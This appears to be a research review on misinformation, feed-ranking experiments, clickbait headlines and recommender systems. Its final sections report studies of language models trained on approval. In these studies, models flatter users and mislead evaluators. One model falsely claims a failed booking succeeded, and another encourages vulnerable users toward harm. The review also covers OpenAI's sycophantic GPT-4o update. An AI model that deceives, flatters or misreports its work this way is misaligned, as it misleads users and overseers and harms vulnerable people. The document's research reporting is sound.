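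These are correlations, and a popular post can attract outrage because more people see it. So McLoughlin and colleagues also showed 730 people headlines that fact-checkers had each judged true or false. Half the headlines were chosen to provoke outrage. People were more willing to share those, and about equally willing to share true and false ones. If false stories provoke more outrage on social media, this could explain why they spread more, even if people have no preference for falsehood or novelty. But the experiment did not vary novelty, so it doesn't rule out an effect of novelty. A new accusation may well provoke more outrage than an old one.

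On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions were also shared by more people who hadn't opened them. Other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern. Someone who shares an article unread can't be responding to new information inside it, though the headline may have been new to them.

Outrage doesn't explain all the evidence either. In the Twitter rumour data, anger words were more common around true rumours than false ones. A general appetite for bad news is an even weaker explanation. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers 6 million Facebook posts by 97 news outlets in six countries, and the negative posts got less engagement than the others.

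### Why invention might beat the truth

False stories are likely to be more novel than true ones because an inventor can choose from everything that might have happened, while a reporter is limited to what did. If the novelty of possible stories follows a bell curve, the most novel of 10 real events will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the most novel of 1,000 invented ones about 3.2. An inventor who selects for novelty will therefore usually have the more novel story.

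This argument leaves out the audience, which has to find the story worth sharing. An invented story usually has to be believable, whereas a reporter can support an unlikely true story with photographs and witnesses. The higher novelty scores in the 2018 study fit the argument but don't test it well, because they measured how unfamiliar a story's subject was. An astonishing lie about a politician who is always in the news could score close to zero.

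Images made with generative AI offer a rough test of whether free invention helps content spread, since their makers don't need an event to photograph. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), AI-generated misinformation on X got 16.9% more reposts and 47.8% more likes than other misinformation. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) finds that AI-generated posts spread mainly through likes rather than reposts and replies, while real images with false captions provoke more discussion. Free invention therefore seems to help somewhat, but more with likes than with reposts. Neither comparison measures how new the content was to the people who saw it, and AI images may also do better because they are prettier or funnier.

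Evidence on believability is mixed. In the 2025 data, the least believable posts got more likes and views than the rest, as we would expect if fabricated claims attract more attention when they are more extreme. But *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023), which used posts from Birdwatch, found that viral misleading posts tended to be easy to believe.

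Much misleading content is factually accurate. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods*, reports research finding that people who often shared fake news also shared accurate articles from reputable outlets that could support the same false narratives. For example, someone who wants to suggest vaccines are dangerous can post a true report of one death after a vaccination and leave out how rare such deaths are. A study that sorts stories into true and false will count this misleading post as true.

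### How often people meet false stories

False stories can spread further than true ones and still make up a small part of what people see. If 1 story in 100 is false and each false story gets twice as many shares as a true one, false stories account for about 2% of shares. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy content is relatively rare and that most users don't encounter it.

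Estimates of how common fake news is on Twitter depend heavily on what researchers count. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found 4,888 shares of links to known fake stories in 60 million tweets around the 2017 French election, or about 1 in 12,000. Yet fake stories averaged 27 shares each, compared with 7 for each article debunking one. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found a share of 10%, but only among tweets that linked to a news outlet, and very active accounts inflated the figure.

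*Studied on social media*, a news release from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes a study of more than 660,000 American voters on Twitter in which about 2,000 people, or 0.3%, spread 80% of the fake news during the 2020 election. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to what these people's followers see. The release also reports that factual but misleading content about vaccines was 46 times more effective at driving vaccine hesitancy than content flagged as false, so people who see few outright falsehoods can still form inaccurate beliefs.

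### Separating people's choices from ranking

The number of retweets a post gets depends on how many people see it and what fraction of them share it. Twitter's public data don't include who saw a post, so researchers can't calculate that fraction. This is less of a problem for the older cascades in the 2018 study, because Twitter ordered its feed mainly by time until 2016. Those cascades are reasonable evidence that people themselves gave disputed falsehoods an advantage, but they can't show whether a modern ranking algorithm increases or reduces that advantage.

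How much people's responses help a post spread depends on which responses the algorithm rewards. In the 2024 election tweets that Li and Gao used to reconstruct X's ranking system, replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% of the engagement with high-credibility posts that had the same total engagement. An algorithm that required a high predicted chance of replies or quotes would therefore tend to hold back the low-credibility posts. In Li and Gao's simulation, such a requirement substantially narrowed the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, while adjusting the weights on each action had little effect on the gap or widened it. In another simulation, recommenders that relied on popularity or on users' social connections spread the most misinformation (Pathak, Spezzano and Pera, 2023, *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation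 Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*).

Unlike observational studies, simulations can change one part of an algorithm while holding the rest fixed, but their results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble people. In *MOSAIC* (2025), where language models played the users, false news got less engagement than factual news even without fact-checking. The researchers suggest that safety training had made the models reluctant to share doubtful claims. Measuring how ranking affects real people requires randomly changing the feeds some of them see.

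## Experiments on feeds and headlines

A feed may be full of angry posts because of the ranking or because of the accounts the user chose to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users to separate these causes. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers asked the user about each tweet, in random order. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

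### What Twitter's ranking selected

The ranking selected tweets that were angrier than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the user's political opponents or allies (0.24). If anger follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means a random ranked tweet is angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users also felt worse about the other party after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

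Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological set for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so the ranking kept people on the platform while choosing political tweets that they said they wanted less than the chronological ones.

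This doesn't show that the ranked tweets were less informative. The researchers didn't check whether any tweet was true, and a user may reject a tweet because it contains unwelcome news. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline too, because ranking influences whom people follow. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) describes a study in which X's recommendations led users to follow new accounts, particularly those of political activists. Posts from these accounts can keep appearing after a user turns the algorithm off. Comparing the two feeds at a single moment may therefore understate how much ranking has changed what people see.

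### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other party and less hostility towards the user's own party. The share of political tweets that attacked the other party stayed about the same.

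A user of such a feed would see fewer insults, but also fewer arguments against what he already believes. A small change to the method avoided much of this problem. If a user says yes to 14 tweets and the feed has room for ten, the original method picks ten of the 14 at random. When the researchers instead chose tweets without hostility to the other party first, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't increase the user's exposure to his own side. The simulation had only 20 tweets per user to choose from, about half of them selected by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find more civil posts from the other party that users would welcome.

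People may choose differently when choosing for someone else. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, and made feeds that were more reliable than one designed to maximise engagement and that they found more satisfying.

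The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people whose preferences and behaviour matched. It also doesn't show that anyone would read the improved feeds, which may contain more serious news than people want after a long day at work.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

The experiment by Stray and colleagues, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, changed what people saw as they used Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the American presidential election. A browser extension intercepted the first posts on each page and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned a rearranged feed. The analysis covers 9,386 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

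- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted political stereotypes.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
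- *Add News* inserted posts from reliable news outlets.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the normal feed. The first three result columns are in standard deviations. Actions are likes, shares and similar responses on all three platforms.

| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | News knowledge | Minutes a day on X | Actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
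| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.028 | +0.48 | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.019 | +0.36 | +0.64 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.51 | −0.55 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.089 | +0.19 | −0.08 |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The average gap was about 40 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rankings reduced it by about 1.5 points.

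Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so there is a fair chance that one would look significant by luck. The polarisation result would not remain significant after a strict correction for this. However, the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction, and two similar experiments had found reductions of 2.1 and 1.0 points, so a small real effect is plausible.

Stray and colleagues report that time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, or about 19 seconds, across all the alternative rankings. That figure may describe only the two bridging rankings, because the supplement gives the same number for those two alone, and a simple average of the five estimates in the table is 0.13 minutes. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. All of these changes are small, which suggests that a platform could try the alternative rankings without losing much engagement.

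The results come from people who used social media partly on a desktop computer and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropouts did not differ noticeably between the groups. The experiment also couldn't show how writers and politicians would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking.

### More news in the feed, but no more knowledge

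*Add News* is the experiment's most direct test of whether better information in a feed leaves people better informed. It took posts from 95 outlets that two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. A quarter of the posts came from outlets on the left, half from moderate ones and a quarter from the right. The software compared these posts with a sample of what the user had recently seen and inserted the most similar ones, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

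To test knowledge, the researchers showed people five recent political headlines, two or three of which they had altered to make them false, and asked which events had really happened. Scores in the *Add News* group fell by 0.089 standard deviations compared with the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.04, so the true effect could be zero, but the result is reasonable evidence against more than a very small improvement on this test.

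The test may have missed some of what people learned. It covered top stories from an election season, which many people in the control group would have heard about on television or from friends. The inserted posts matched each user's interests, so someone whose feed was mostly about football would tend to get football news, which wouldn't help with a question about Congress.

*Add News* reduced polarisation but also worsened people's reported experience of the platforms. The researchers measured experience by asking users whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. They suggest that news is often upsetting, and that inserted posts may have displaced ones people valued. A feed with more reliable news can be less pleasant to use, so a platform that relied on satisfaction surveys might remove the news.

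*Challenging Stereotypes* comes closest to rewarding surprise. It used a language model to find "ideologically surprising" posts, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California, and to exclude those that were trivial, conspiratorial or meant to provoke outrage. Users responded to posts 0.64 more times a day, an increase of about 11%, but they reported worse experiences, and their news knowledge did not detectably change.

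This fits the worry that surprise produces activity without knowledge, but the test is weak because the news questions didn't cover the topics of the surprising posts. A user could have learned a lot about solar power in Texas and got the same score. A better test would ask people about claims in the posts they had seen, and ask the control group the same questions.

Across all five rankings, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats and did not detectably change among Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the result may be due to chance, but it deserves a follow-up. If the effect is real, some rankings that make politics calmer also leave some users less informed.

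### Feeds and the accuracy of beliefs

A stricter test of a feed measures people's beliefs immediately before and after they read it, on a question with a true answer. Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen ran this kind of test with 1,500 people in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). Their conference paper of the same title (2024) describes the design.

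In the first stage, 500 Americans read short arguments on six topics, with 12 posts on each, and voted posts up or down. Three of the topics were predictions that nobody could check yet, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. People upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with what they already believed and 24% of those that disagreed. They also voted more often on toxic posts, whether up or down.

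In the second stage, another 1,000 people rated how likely each prediction was from 0 to 100, read three posts and rated it again. The researchers measured error as

error = (T − B)²

where B is the person's belief and T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. July 2023 did turn out to be the hottest on record, so someone who moved from 60 to 70 on that question reduced her error from 1,600 to 900.

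Each person saw posts selected by one of five rules. The first chose posts at random. The second, engagement ranking, chose those with the most votes, up or down. A personalised version showed liberals and conservatives the posts that their own side had upvoted most. Bridging-based ranking chose posts with the most even balance of upvotes from both sides. Intelligence-based ranking chose posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had tended to pass over, because these might contain facts that the reader's side was neglecting.

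Participants liked the posts that personalised engagement ranking showed them, but this rule led to less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other, including random selection. Since people mostly upvote what they agree with, the rule gave participants more arguments for what their side already thought. The results only partly supported the researchers' prediction that intelligence-based ranking would lead to the most accurate beliefs.

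Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that a feed can please people while making their beliefs less accurate. The evidence is still limited, because only three questions had true answers, and the result on each could have depended on which side's arguments happened to be right. Repeating the experiment with 50 factual questions would show whether the pattern is general. Real platforms also use many signals besides upvotes from people with similar politics. Burton and colleagues compared the rules by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 from the participants in each condition. They avoided standard significance tests because drawing more groups would have made any difference look significant.

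### Does following the news help?

Experiments that change how much news people get, rather than how a feed ranks it, have had more encouraging results. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025), Sacha Altay, Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks, with notifications on. Some followed news organisations and others followed accounts on subjects such as cooking. Those who followed news organisations knew more about current affairs afterwards and were better at telling true stories from false ones.

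This seems to conflict with the *Add News* result, but differences between the experiments could explain it. A notification from an account someone agreed to follow probably gets more attention than an extra post in a long feed. *Add News* also took place during an American election, when the main stories were hard to avoid. An experiment could test whether attention makes the difference by giving people the same news posts either as notifications or in a feed.

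Ordinary feeds also carry some useful information. In an experiment published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months during the 2020 American election. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and their knowledge of the news fell. So on balance, users were learning about the news from reshared posts, which are often blamed for misinformation.

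Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Participants' news knowledge fell by about 0.19 standard deviations, but they gained about an hour of free time a day and reported slightly higher well-being. This fits Hébert and Zhong's model, in which a platform leaves people better informed but takes more of their time than the information is worth. It doesn't prove the model, since well-being could have improved for other reasons, such as seeing friends more often.

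### Headlines that withhold the answer

A headline writer can raise or lower clicks without changing the article by choosing how much the headline reveals. In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein argued that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. In his account, they experience the gap as a kind of deprivation and look for the missing information to relieve it.

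Loewenstein described an experiment in which people clicked on blank squares on a screen to uncover either a different animal under each square or parts of one large animal. People uncovered more squares when there was a single animal to identify, although identifying it was of no use to them. Loewenstein also noted that the answer often disappoints people, so the strength of their curiosity is a poor guide to how much they will value what they learn.

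This explains why clicks can favour the less informative of two headlines. "Cardiologists now warn against this common breakfast" doesn't name the breakfast, so the reader has to click to find out. "Eating a lot of bacon is bad for your heart" tells her immediately, so she may learn what she needs and move on. A system that counts clicks will record the second headline as a failure, even though it served her better.

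In a 2014 Facebook survey, 80% of the time users preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before they clicked. The company said it would reduce the reach of clickbait, using two signals besides clicks: how long people spent on an article before returning to Facebook, and how many people liked, commented on or shared a link compared with how many clicked it. These signals would detect articles that readers abandon in disappointment, but not false articles that people read to the end and share with approval.

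The largest body of evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a website that became famous for headlines that raised a question without answering it. Before choosing a headline for a story, its editors showed different versions to randomly chosen visitors. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues published the records in 2021 as the Upworthy Research Archive, which contains 32,487 experiments from 2013 to 2015. Because editors often tried several headlines for the same story, researchers can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the subject.

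Withholding information did not always increase clicks. In *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), Marianne Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used the archive to study how concrete a headline should be. Making a quite specific headline less specific tended to bring in more clicks, but making a vague headline vaguer reduced them.

Loewenstein's theory can account for both results, because people have to know something about a subject before they can notice what they are missing. The headline "What this nurse found in her father's coat changed her life" gives readers enough detail to wonder what she found, while "You need to see this" gives them hardly anything to wonder about. An editor who wants clicks therefore has a reason to reveal part of the story but withhold the answer.

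Headlines attracted clicks through negativity as well as curiosity. Claire Robertson and colleagues reported in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) that each extra negative word in an Upworthy headline of average length raised its click rate by 2.3%. This increase is relative, so a click rate of 1.5% would rise to about 1.53%. The effect is small for one reader, but an editor who picks the winning headline in each of thousands of tests will gradually end up with more negative headlines.

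These experiments are strong evidence about what makes people click, at least among Upworthy's visitors a decade ago. They didn't measure what people learned or whether they were glad they had clicked. To test whether withholding an answer makes readers worse off, researchers could randomly assign people vague or specific headlines for the same articles, then quiz everyone on the facts a day later, including those who didn't click. If the group shown specific headlines clicked less but knew more, editors who chose headlines by click rate would be choosing the ones that leave people less informed.

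### Clicks that follow position and popularity

Clicks can depend on an article's displayed popularity as well as its content. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose one of ten headlines about the same event. For 204 participants, the researchers displayed like and share counts assigned at random. The articles with the most likes got 21% of clicks and those with the fewest got 7.2%, compared with the 10% expected if people chose blindly.

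These counts carried no information about the articles, yet they predicted clicks better than either the article's politics or its position. A platform that treated the clicks as a sign of quality would promote articles that had high counts by luck, and promotion would bring them more likes. The effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory, because the researchers exaggerated the differences between the counts and made everyone choose an article.

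Position in the list had a similar effect. Articles were again placed at random, and those at the top got 17.8% of clicks, compared with 7.8% for those at the bottom. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, found the same pattern among 585 people who looked at screenshots of a popular Reddit feed and selected posts they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. A post with a 30% chance of selection at the top would have about a 20% chance in those positions.

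People rarely said that a post's position had influenced them, and position made no significant difference to how trustworthy, relevant or well made they considered the post. So a click may show only that the post was near the top. Unlike D'Ignazi and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found no significant effect of vote and comment counts. One likely reason is that all the posts came from the top of a popular feed, so their counts did little to distinguish them.

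### When unfamiliar items help

Engagement ranking does not always narrow what people read. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that compared posts chosen by an algorithm with posts shared by other users. The algorithm showed users fewer novel posts, meaning posts that differed from the rest of what they saw, but users engaged with these posts much more. Suppose a user opens two of the 40 novel posts his friends share and six of the 30 an algorithm shows him. He has read more novel posts from the algorithm even though it showed him fewer.

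The difference probably comes from relevance. Friends share what they find interesting, whereas an algorithm can select unfamiliar items that the user is likely to enjoy. The experiment measured engagement, so we can't tell from it whether the extra reading was worthwhile.

*More of the Same?*, by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, measured both clicks and readers' opinions. In the study, 166 people chose news articles and received a new feed two days later. For one group, 70% of the new feed resembled their earlier choices, and for the other only 30% did. People clicked less in the second session, particularly on the less familiar feed, although the evidence for a difference between the groups was borderline. Yet people with the more familiar feed were no more satisfied with the articles they chose and didn't consider the recommendations better. A system that relied on clicks might therefore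 favour the more familiar feed without making readers more satisfied. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google tested exploration on a much larger scale in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021). They changed a recommender that serves billions of users to show people more items outside their known interests. They measured the long-term effect by how many casual users became core users, who visit much more often. They identified serendipity, meaning recommendations that are both unexpected and relevant, as the quality that improved the long-term experience.

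This supports the prediction by Besbes and colleagues that showing users unfamiliar items can serve them better than always recommending safe choices. It also gives platforms a commercial reason to show unfamiliar items. But becoming a core user is still a form of engagement, and people may return every day because they have discovered a subject they love or because they have formed a habit they would like to break.

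Greater variety doesn't always improve accuracy. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes experiments in which people's beliefs moved towards the views they saw repeatedly, and presents random recommendations as a way to make those beliefs less rigid. This would help someone who was confidently wrong, but it might also make someone who was right less sure.

Netflix users pay for a subscription, so the company has more reason than an advertising platform to care whether they are satisfied. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a model of viewing from the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. They checked it against an experiment that randomly changed how prominently different kinds of title appeared. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

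According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16%. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%. The popular titles and the older algorithm would also make viewing less diverse. Moderately popular titles benefit most from personalised recommendations, because many people would like them but a general list wouldn't show them to the right people.

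Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say precisely how much users benefit from Netflix's recommendations. They expect that people who keep their subscriptions are generally better off, but their model adds a single bonus to a title's appeal whenever Netflix recommends it, without distinguishing between the reasons a recommendation leads someone to watch. A viewer may watch a recommended documentary because she is delighted to discover it, or because it was at the top of the screen and she was too tired to look further. Netflix records the same amount of viewing in both cases, although in the second she might have enjoyed something else more.

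## Language models trained on approval and engagement

A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is an ambiguous signal, as viewing time is on Netflix. The user may have liked the answer because it solved his problem or because it told him he was right. Researchers call an answer sycophantic if it endorses what the user believes or hopes even when that is false or unwise. A model trained on approval can learn to give sycophantic answers as well as helpful ones, because both are rewarded.

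### How approval turns into flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's preferences.) In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

original probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the man who wants to open a restaurant would originally have received a flattering answer 30% of the time and a frank one 70% of the time, and the reward model scores flattering answers 1 point higher. With β at 1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 2.7, and its probability becomes 54%. With β at 2, it becomes 76%. If the original model had flattered him only 1% of the time, the same reward with β at 1 would raise this to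 just 2.7%, so a model that is already confident of the right answer changes much less.

The 1-point gap comes from the people who compare answers, but their choosing agreement most of the time isn't enough to produce it. The reward model learns how strongly they prefer each answer, measured in log-odds. Suppose they choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Overall they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.09, so a reward model that fits their choices exactly will, on average, score corrections slightly higher.

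Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when users rate answers to their own questions, as with a thumbs-up.

Researchers have tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. Training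 on approval can therefore improve a model's answers to most questions while making the rest worse, and an average over all questions may hide the decline.

### Answers that only look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell correct model output from incorrect output in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with checkable answers. One task was to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question and argue for the choice, and the other was to write short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge output from before and after training, with a bonus for judging correctly. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten.

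For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

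Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
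| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The untrained model had often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, but the trained model argued consistently, quoted selectively and invented statistics that people found convincing. Programs generated after training were harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which even incorrect programs often passed.

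Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now well out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. The time limits also matter, because a reader with an hour would probably accept fewer wrong answers. But chatbot users often spend less than three minutes checking an answer, and many ask because they don't know the answer themselves.

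### Learning which users to please

A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will score its answer, but it can adapt to a user based on what the user has written. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when the user also supplies the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had trained to behave safely, and used a second model to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

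In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about drugs, theft or violence and rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot was encouraging them within a few rounds.

Few real users would reward that, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did. The background given for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the background did not describe them as gullible.

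Training on approval rewards a chatbot for treating vulnerable users differently. If 98% of users reward sound advice and the vulnerable 2% reward encouragement, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98% of them, but one that gives each group what it rewards pleases them all. This targeting is hard to detect because 100 conversations with randomly chosen users would include only about two with vulnerable users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

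Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so their experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful answers. It shows that a model trained with a simple method will learn to find and exploit such people if they exist and the model can recognise them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than six months later, OpenAI had to withdraw a model that it had trained partly on user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

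The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used more recent data and memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Several checks before the release failed to stop it:

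- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

OpenAI relied on the trials despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. The company had just added such ratings to the training, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both training and the trials. The testers' concerns were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

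On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault affecting only 2% of them, the share in the simulated experiment, would reach 10 million people.

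OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed. The episode is therefore strong evidence that tests of approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy.

### Competing for a simulated audience

A chatbot usually answers one person at a time, but companies also use language models to write for large audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. The title is El and Zou's name for competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour.

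The model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each commented on both versions and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version most of them chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the writing for faults.

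The table shows the results of text feedback. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points. The other columns show the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found each fault.

| Task and fault | Qwen gain | Qwen fault, before → after | Llama gain | Llama fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
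| Elections: populist language | 3.04 | 26.69 → 29.87 | 4.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.51 | 1.60 → 1.86 | 2.43 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

The paper's abstract pairs some gains and harms from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. In the run that produced the sales gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Its social media figures all come from the same run, Qwen trained with text feedback.

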